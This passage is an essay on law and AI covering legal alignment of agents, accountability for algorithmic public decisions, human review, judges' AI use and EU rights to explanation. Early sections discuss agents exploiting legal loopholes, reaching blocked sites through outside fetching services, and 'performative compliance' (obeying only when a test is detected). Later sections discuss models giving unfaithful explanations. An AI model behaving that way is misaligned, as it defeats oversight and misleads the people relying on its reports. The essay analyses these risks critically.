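That wording is convenient, but it does not avoid the problem of intent. If a human wrote a false sales forecast, whether it was fraud would depend on what they knew and meant. For an agent, a developer would need a substitute for that knowledge and intent, such as whether the agent had the true figures in its files when it wrote the forecast. Copyright-Bench and SCRAPEBENCH avoid this problem because a person can infringe copyright or breach a contract without intending to. We can infer little from their results about how well agents would avoid fraud.

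### Obeying the letter

Anyone who trains an agent to score well on legal tests may get an agent that passes them while defeating the law's purpose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kolt and colleagues accept that such an agent might search for loopholes nobody had noticed. SCRAPEBENCH has a mild example of how ambiguous such behavior can be. GPT-5.2 reached 409 sites through outside services that fetched the pages for it. Few of the sites had blocked it first, so it probably wasn't trying to evade a block, and the researchers sensibly counted this as ordinary access. But an agent could use the same technique to get past a block while literally never visiting the site.

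Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might train systems to take Hart's internal point of view towards the law. They also recommend that testers search for evasions that standard tests miss. Lawyers exploit loopholes too, and professional rules limit this by banning frivolous claims.

Hernandez Delgado objects that developers have no dependable way to make an agent internalise any constraint, whether it is law or moral values. An agent might learn to behave lawfully only when it detects a test, which she calls "performative compliance". She argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that law is easier to instil than moral values.

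The researchers have not shown that obedience to law is easier to instil than ethical conduct, but failures to obey the law are often easier to detect. They could check whether a picture was under copyright, but would have found it much harder to agree on whether an agent had treated a photographer well. However, if the agent recognises the test, the result will not show how it behaves elsewhere, even when the rule is clear.

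### Is human law enough?

Lawmakers wrote most laws for people, who work slowly and can do only limited harm alone. Kolt warns that billions of agents might make rapid decisions that are each harmless and lawful but destructive in combination. Lawmakers also assumed that enforcement would be imperfect. A self-driving car that always obeyed the speed limit would not speed even to get someone to hospital in an emergency. Agents may also help write the rules that govern them. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to Claude's constitution, and the models drafted some of its text.

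Kolt replies that law has long had to deal with companies and governments, which are more powerful than any individual, though he admits that its record with them is mixed. The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because companies and governments act through people whom a court can question and punish. However, proponents of legal alignment do not rely on agents' obedience alone, and Kolt and colleagues insist that legal alignment cannot replace regulating those who build and use AI.

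Their broader answer is that the law sets only a minimum standard of good conduct. Much harmful behaviour is legal, and an agent that obeyed every statute could still flatter its user or waste their time. This is a good answer to the complaint that the law demands too little, because the need for ethics as well as law is no reason to let agents commit fraud.

It is a weaker answer when the law demands too much, as in the emergency or under the unjust statutes discussed earlier. In *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), O'Keefe avoided part of this problem by defining a law-following AI as one that complies with "some defined set" of human rules. He told a critic of the paper that following all laws seemed "both hard and unnecessary". But if developers choose the set, they decide which public rules count, and legal alignment loses some of the democratic legitimacy that was its main attraction. A legislature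 could choose it instead, at least for agents that work for the government. Hernandez Delgado reports that O'Keefe and colleagues want certification before deployment in such high-risk uses, and the legislature could specify which laws an agent must obey to be certified.

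## Who is accountable for a decision that a learned system makes or shapes?

Certifying a system before deployment would not prevent every unlawful decision. When a learned system contributes to one, somebody has to answer for it to the person it harmed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made English landowners render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead.

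Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone is still a forum if parliament may act on the ombudsman's report. Bovens thinks accountability requires some prospect of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

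On this definition, publishing a system's code does not make anyone accountable, because no particular forum has to examine it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's framework to machine learning, similarly reports the view that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

Suppose the authority in the allowance example buys a learned system from a company. The company trains it on officials' past decisions, and an official signs the refusals it recommends. The system recommends refusing the allowance to a homeless woman who is entitled to it, and the official signs the refusal.

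| Contributor | What they can explain | Who can question them | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials whose past decisions became the data | Why they refused earlier applicants | Usually nobody, once those cases are closed | None for the new refusal |
| Company that built the system | How it trained and tested the system | The authority or a regulator | Fine or lost contract |
| Authority that bought it | Why it chose the system and what checks it made | Court, parliament, auditor | Order to pay, resignations |
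| Official who signed | What they looked at before signing | Manager or appeal tribunal | Reversal, discipline |

The official the woman deals with probably knows least about why the system recommended a refusal. The company knows more but has no duty to justify the refusal to her. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which each contributor did something defensible, or at least small, and none can account for the result.

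The obvious solution is to make the authority answer for the whole decision, since Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation. The authority holds the legal power to grant the allowance and chose to exercise it through a company's software. To answer properly, it would need a contract that gives it access to the system and the test results. It could later recover its losses from the company, but that would be between the two of them.

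The system itself seems poorly suited to be the actor. A language model can generate answers to a forum's questions, but those answers may not describe how it reached the decision. In the experiment on confidentiality agreements, the models' answers included results of formal reasoning that the models had not carried out. The authority can retrain a faulty system or switch it off, which may protect later applicants but does not compensate the one already affected. It also lets whoever bought the system avoid explaining why they bought it.

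### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care. The parents pay part of the cost. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to claim benefits and then sent those people home. Politicians demanded tougher checks. That year the authority began using a learned model to decide which childcare claims its staff should examine.

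The model learned from past claims that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. They could not see what had raised a score. The model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave claimants without it a higher score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which the tax authority could check directly, so it did not need to treat nationality as a sign of risk.

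An examination could ruin a family because the authority read the benefits statute as all or nothing. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €8,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid €1,900 of the remaining €2,000, but not the last €100, the authority reclaimed the entire €8,000. It often treated such parents as fraudsters and refused them a manageable payment plan. Many ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The first official estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and the government later recognised some 40,000. Child protection services placed more than 1,600 of their children in care, although Statistics Netherlands did not find that the scandal had made such placements more likely.

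The model was only part of the cause. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies. In one case, they themselves chose a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. If the model had picked claims at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though the harm would not have fallen so disproportionately on those without Dutch nationality.

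Several safeguards failed. The officials who examined high-scoring claims had no way to tell whether there was a good reason for a score. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority that August but could only recommend a remedy. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the statute left room to reclaim a proportionate amount. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

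The parents could go to an ombudsman and a court, but the ombudsman could not enforce anything and the court shared the authority's mistaken reading of the law. And no forum could ask why nationality counted against a claimant until it knew that the model used nationality.

In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each affected parent at least €30,000. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which in effect moved public money from one part of the state to another.

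### France's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed the administration to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The senators who challenged the law argued that the administration would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They added that if an algorithm could learn, officials would not know which rules had produced a decision.

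The council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but only because of the conditions attached to it. The administration must state in its notice to the person that an algorithm produced the decision, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents that description, the algorithm may not decide alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, and the person must be able to appeal. The body responsible for the processing, called the controller, must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to that person. The council concluded from this last condition that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and validation may not be the sole basis of a decision.

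Most learned systems do not revise anything while in use, because engineers fix the parameters beforehand. On a narrow reading, the prohibition therefore does not apply to them. A broader reading also has support. The government had told the council that the law excluded algorithms that nobody can explain, for example because they are self-learning, and allowed only those that carry out steps their designer programmed. The council's official commentary also refers to self-learning algorithms in general.

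The broad reading would, oddly, forbid a learned score with ten published weights, which anyone could check with a calculator, and permit a hand-written program too complicated for any official to follow. But fixing the parameters does not solve everything either. The council approved the law partly because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the controller had defined in advance. An authority that tests and approves a fixed model has arguably adopted the model's rules as its own. It still has to explain to a refused applicant how those rules applied to her, and if the rules are millions of parameters, approving them does not help it do that.

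The most sensible interpretation is therefore that a fixed model may decide alone if the controller can explain its individual results, and that every retraining is a revision that must be validated again. This would allow many simple learned systems but, with present methods of explanation, exclude most large neural networks.

The prohibition covers only decisions that rest solely on an algorithm. The Dutch risk model might well have fallen outside it, because an official examined the claims that the model selected. An administration can still use a system that cannot be explained if a person really reviews each case before the decision is made. The protection this gives depends on what reviewers do in practice.

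### Do human reviewers correct automated advice?

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They might have left the other results unchanged because they agreed with the software, but some staff said they lacked the time or feared having to justify a change to their managers.

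Experiments can separate agreement from deference by including advice known to be wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of students followed it. Researchers call both kinds of error automation bias.

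Reviewers also reject good advice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked more than 500 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court. Workers who saw a statistical model's prediction did better than those who did not, but worse than the model alone. They also responded to its scores in ways that raised their predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

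It is easy to underestimate how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose that a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer notices 60 of the mistakes, which sounds impressive, but also changes 10% of the 900 correct decisions. The final number of errors is

(100 − 60) + 90 = 130

so the review has made things worse. To reduce errors, the reviewer has to correct more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones. An authority that records only how often its staff override the system can't tell whether they do.

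Some evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The staff followed the scores less often when they were wrong, even where overriding them required a supervisor's approval. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory task provides, because the cases were real and nobody had planted the errors. The staff also had information from the call and from official records. But the students in the flight simulator had reliable instruments too, so access to better information does not guarantee that people will use it.

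Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who decided on a teacher's contract after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any experiment. In the second, they followed negative advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to test, because the second and third experiments differed in both sample and date.

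Algorithmic advice may make little difference to judges' decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge received a defendant's risk scores. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions about release before trial. Only one judge took part, so other judges might respond differently.

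These studies undermine the assumption, common in legislation, that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes, though they do not support a general claim that people approve whatever it recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make matters worse by giving flawed systems an appearance of safety. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show beforehand that the planned oversight works.

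A reviewer who cannot correct the system may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the system and its makers at their own expense. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed at her job, but the company had designed that job, which was to watch a car that seldom required her to intervene.

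The charge does not fit every case. After the Dutch scandal, the heaviest public consequences fell on ministers rather than on the officials who had examined the claims. But the risk exists whenever the reviewer signs the decision and someone else controls the model, the caseload and the time allowed. Accountability would then require separate explanations from the reviewer, who can fairly answer for ignoring a payslip on the screen, and from the authority, which has to answer for giving the reviewer four minutes and an unexplained score.

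### Judges who use AI

Judges are more independent than benefits officials, and they have to publish reasons in their own names. If a judge lets AI write those reasons, the losing party may read an explanation that nobody has thought through. The leading discussion of this is the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute over school fees.

A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, refused to allow it. He later ordered that the children stay at their school while the father tried to appeal, and his judgment on that order contained at least 11 faulty citations. Some gave the wrong reference for a real case or attributed a quotation to the wrong case. One cited a case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", that did not exist. Lawyers for both parents agreed that the mother's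 counsel had not supplied the false references.

Three judges of the Johannesburg court upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Two expressly declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Section 34 of the South African constitution gives everyone the right to have legal disputes decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She wrote that she would have held that this right had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that the true decision-maker was a machine.

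That statement is hypothetical and comes from one judge of three, so the court did not decide that delegating a judgment to AI is unconstitutional. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) calls Opperman's opinion the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world. This may be right, and her reasoning is persuasive, but a discussion does not bind later courts as a holding would. "An essential quality of law is its verifiability", she wrote, and a party who looks up an invented case has nothing to check.

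For the parents, she decided the question again using real law and reached the same result. It was harder to decide what should happen to the acting judge. South Africa's Judicial Service Commission disciplines judges but has no part in appointing acting ones, and its power over them is doubtful in practice once their term ends. A court can decline to invite them back but, as Opperman pointed out, this imposes no sanction, puts no findings on record, and leaves the person free to practise as a lawyer. She sent the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its authority over them throughout. In Bovens's terms, the acting judge was an actor whose conduct needed explaining, and the court had to search for a forum to hear the explanation.

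India's Supreme Court has been much stricter about the decision itself. On 2 July 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which the High Court of South Africa has quoted at length, it set aside a company tribunal's decision and the appeal ruling that confirmed it. It declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the false material had no bearing on the result. Courts must set such decisions aside, but the ruling does not restrict what the court called the rightful use of AI. In the state of Kerala, a 2025 High Court policy goes further and forbids district court judges to use AI to reach findings or decide cases.

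The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it can harm a party who did nothing wrong. Under that rule, the mother in the South African case would have lost a correct order because of the judge's mistake, and her children's schooling would have been uncertain again until another judge heard the case. Opperman's approach protects such a party better, provided the appeal court actually starts afresh.

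English guidance is more permissive. It makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and warns them not to enter confidential information into public chatbots, but otherwise allows supervised use. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal has said publicly that he used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment, and he called it "jolly useful". South Africa has not settled its rules. Its judges resolved in July 2026 that a policy should specify permitted and prohibited uses, but the draft was still not final that October, Mawson (2026) reported in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. The same month, a labour court criticised an official who had relied on a non-existent judgment, presumably from AI, in letting six former Post Office workers pursue dismissal claims. According to Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, the official's ruling was void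 because insolvency protections barred the claims, not because of the non-existent judgment.

These rules all depend on distinguishing assistance from delegation. As a trainee in 1999, Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, and the losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the parties had agreed to Milo's help and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. Milo would apply the same test to AI. He cites a reported Quebec ruling that set aside an award because invented citations indicated that the arbitrator had handed the decision to an AI tool. He also describes the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for small construction disputes, which drafts an award for a trained human to review and finalise. The parties have consented to this, which is not normally true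 in a court case.

In the experiments, people reviewing a draft often missed mistakes, and a clerk's draft carries the same risk. A judge can at least ask the clerk why a case is missing, and the clerk can be fired over a fabricated one. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew faulty orders after a staff member in each judge's chambers had used AI, and both had to explain themselves to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

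In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. He says statistical systems cannot supply such reasons because their outputs are correlations rather than reasons about the particular case. That is true of a risk score, but a language model can write about the particular case at length, and often sensibly. His argument is stronger on the requirement that someone can defend the reasons, because a model that drafts a judgment is not bound by an oath or answerable to a disciplinary body.

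It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a judge has met that requirement. In both Johannesburg and Quebec, false citations raised the suspicion that AI had written part of the decision, and in Johannesburg it remains a suspicion. As models invent fewer cases, a judge could sign an AI's judgment unread without leaving false citations as evidence, and the parties would still have been denied a hearing before a judge. A rule that punishes only fabricated citations would miss this, even though the judge had delegated the whole decision. Courts could require judges to record how they used AI and let an appeal court inspect the record, but someone would still have to suspect a problem before the court would look.

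## How can a person contest a decision made by a learned system?

Courts and reviewers seldom look for mistakes in decisions that nobody challenges. Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and changed, therefore starts with what the affected person can find out. For example, the homeless woman who was refused the allowance despite being entitled to it by statute needs notice of the refusal and of the fact that the authority used software in the decision. She needs reasons, so that she can tell whether the refusal rests on her income, her missing address or a typing error. She also needs evidence, including the data about her and some way to check how the system used them. Someone with the power to change the result must then review her case. If she wins, she needs a remedy, such as the payments she missed.

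A person with a good case can still lose if information is missing from their file. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could go to court, but some received files full of blacked-out text.

### Three European rights to an explanation

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation in three places. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law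 that authorises automated decisions, as the allowance statute might, must itself set out suitable safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" could have made these rights easy to avoid. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated a score and a bank then refused a loan. The agency could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that its decision was not solely automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). By the same reasoning, Article 22 should still cover the woman's case if an official signed the refusal as a matter of routine. An authority that ran its own software could still argue that the ruling covers only scores from a separate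 company.

The two newer laws avoid the word "solely":

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Explanation and, in most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Explanation, human intervention, and review of the assessment and the decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
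| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Open to argument until 2 December 2027 |

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article on the three rights, gives the date for the credit rules. The directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by November 2025, so a borrower's exact rights depend on the country.

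A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services. Another firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, says the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, so the woman could argue that it already applies to benefit decisions. The authority could reply that no system on the list counts as high-risk until the postponed rules begin. Even if she won, Article 86 would give her only an explanation, not a review. The dispute hardly matters to borrowers because, as Górski notes, Article 86 applies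 only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation, and the credit directive does.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to let companies rely on its contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

### Five years over a ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

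An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The ruling was final, but the company told CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, and CK sued again. An expert then advised the Vienna court that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

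The Court of Justice decided in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It must also show her which of her data the system used. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets defeat such requests was therefore invalid.

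The ruling does more to limit secrecy than to help people verify what a company tells them. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information if nobody could check it. The Court of Justice did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its account contradicted the actual assessment. But it did not give CK a right to the expert's full list, and any check that involves trade secrets or other people's data depends on a regulator or judge. The ruling also came more than five years after CK won her first case. Later claimants will benefit from it, but few people could wait that long for a phone contract or a welfare payment.

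### Secret methods in Wisconsin and Spain

American law has no general right to an explanation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how little explanation a person may get, even when facing prison. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

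The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the program, and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores are based on data about groups. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the inputs is useful but would not reveal a mistake in the method. A defendant might confirm that the program has his correct age and never learn that it gives age far too much weight. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but the judge cannot learn from them whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

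In some areas, American statutes give people greater rights. Lenders must state specific reasons for refusing credit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the federal consumer finance agency advised in 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not avoid this duty by calling its model too complex to explain. The agency withdrew the advice in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

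In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give a foundation access to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. The foundation, Civio, campaigns for open government and had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO rejected some eligible people. The government had refused on grounds of intellectual property and security, and two lower courts had agreed.

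Civio was not appealing against a particular refusal, so the judgment did not itself correct anyone's discount. But it allows an organisation with programmers and lawyers to find errors that a single applicant would miss, which may help more people than giving each applicant a page of code.

However, programmers wrote BOSCO's rules by hand, so a reader can compare them with the regulation. A reader would learn much less from the source code of a learned system. An engineer could run the same training program on the decisions of officials who followed the allowance statute and on the decisions of officials who refused every homeless applicant. The two resulting systems would differ only in their parameters, which few people could interpret. A right to see code would therefore have to include access to the trained model, or at least a way to test cases on it.

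### Counterfactual explanations

In CK's case, the Court of Justice mentioned one form of explanation that might be sufficient. The company could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Machine-learning researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea as a way to explain a decision without opening up the model. If x describes the applicant and f is the model, a program searches for a nearby description x′ that would have succeeded:

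minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = granted

The program only has to run the model on altered applications, so this is cheap, and most people can understand the result.

Suppose a man without a fixed address earns 1,150 a month. His income is over the allowance's limit of 1,000, so he applies under the clause that lets the authority help where refusal would cause undue hardship. A learned system scores each such applicant and recommends a grant at 60 points or more. He gets 55. The system adds one point for every 10 less in income and 20 points for a fixed address.

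| Change to his application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Refused |
| 50 less income | 60 | Granted |
| A fixed address | 75 | Granted |

"With 50 less income you would have been accepted" and "With a fixed address you would have been accepted" are therefore both true. The first gives the applicant no ground for complaint, because a lower income is a good sign of hardship. The second shows that the system counted homelessness against him, even though the statute requires no address and losing a home is hardly evidence that someone can manage without help.

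A search for the smallest change would not reliably find the second sentence, because someone has to decide whether getting an address is a bigger change than losing 50 in income, and there is no natural way to compare them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes an inadmissible feature and is robust enough to suggest a serious possibility of error, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

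People who want to challenge a decision need different counterfactuals from people who want to do better next time. Advice for a future application, which researchers call recourse, should concern things a person can change, such as their debts. Grounds for a challenge often concern race, sex or age, which a person can't easily change. Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should adapt.

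An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose one that is harmless to itself. It might satisfy the court's suggestion with the sentence about income and never mention the address. The man has some protection, because the explanation must also let him understand which of his data the system used. If that data includes his address, he knows what to ask about. But if the model inferred homelessness from a missing electricity bill, he would have to recognise the missing bill as a proxy for homelessness.

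A full check can require many tests because it has to change inadmissible features in combination as well as one at a time. In an example from Huang and Grote, a woman who is not white is refused an interview. She would also have been refused as a white woman or as a man who is not white, but would have got an interview as a white man. Testing each feature separately would miss this. With k inadmissible features that each have one alternative, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

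Sometimes the right counterfactual is not enough to win a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Showing that better test results would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his results and was irrelevant to the work. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the former. This seems right for the homeless man too. The sentence about the address should oblige the authority to reconsider his case, but a reviewer still has to decide whether refusal would cause him undue hardship.

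### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations cannot establish that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have accepted an otherwise identical applicant who earned €10 more. If two people this similar should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but the error might be accepting the other applicant rather than refusing her.

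Similar proofs exist for two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear model around a person's data to estimate which way each feature pushed the prediction. Anchors looks for a few facts that, when held fixed, nearly always keep the result the same as other facts vary. Even if people's intuitions about how lending should work are correct, a conflict between those intuitions and an explanation shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's data, as most models do.

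Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence that the system used incorrect data and that the correct data would have changed the result. Another is relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as handwritten notes and earlier drafts from a student accused of using AI to cheat.

The remaining kind comes from training many models in the same way, with equally reasonable choices about technical details. Imagine that 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 accept her. If she ought to be accepted, 60 of them are wrong, and if she ought to be refused, 40 are wrong. A model drawn at random from this group therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, or in general

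P(wrong) ≥ min(share that accept, share that refuse)

A bank that learned this would have a good reason to look at her application again.

This test would not help the homeless woman from the start of this section. If engineers trained 100 models on the officials' past decisions, all 100 could learn to refuse people without an address. Because the models would share the same mistake, they would all agree, and the lower bound on the chance of error would be zero. Agreement among models is reassuring only if their training data record what the law requires.

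The argument against counterfactuals is also narrower than it first seems. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the organisation's own aims, such as lending to people who will repay, and they are right that a counterfactual cannot show whether someone would have repaid. But the law also forbids making decisions on some grounds, and a counterfactual can be good evidence that a decision was made on one of them. For example, an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex has acted unlawfully even if another candidate would have done the job better.

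Górski, like Medvedeva and McBride, thinks that technical explanations are the wrong kind of answer to give people. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy a legal duty on paper but leave the consumer unable to act. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret highlighting that marked the passages most important to a model's output. He points out that we ask judges for the facts, the legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not for a record of their brain activity. He thinks a bank owes its customers the same, and that the right to an explanation already requires it.

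Górski's standard would expose the homeless woman's refusal as one the statute cannot justify. But calling every technical explanation a "regulatory fiction" is too harsh, because the counterfactual about the address gives the man with 1,150 a month something he can use. Where the authority has discretion, a legal justification alone might even hide the problem. An official could write that the man's income was too high for a finding of hardship, which sounds lawful, when the score had depended on his address.

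SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect the legal duty with the technical methods fails to do so. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed several current methods through a questionnaire and interviews, and the researchers could not conclude that any of them complied with the GDPR. The scholars tended to judge an explanation by whether it would let people exercise their rights.

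### Do a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its answer?

A language model can write the kind of justification that Górski wants. He suggests supporting it with logical rules written by experts, because models can produce convincing but false explanations. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what made the model decide as it did, and even an accurate and lawful justification may not be faithful.

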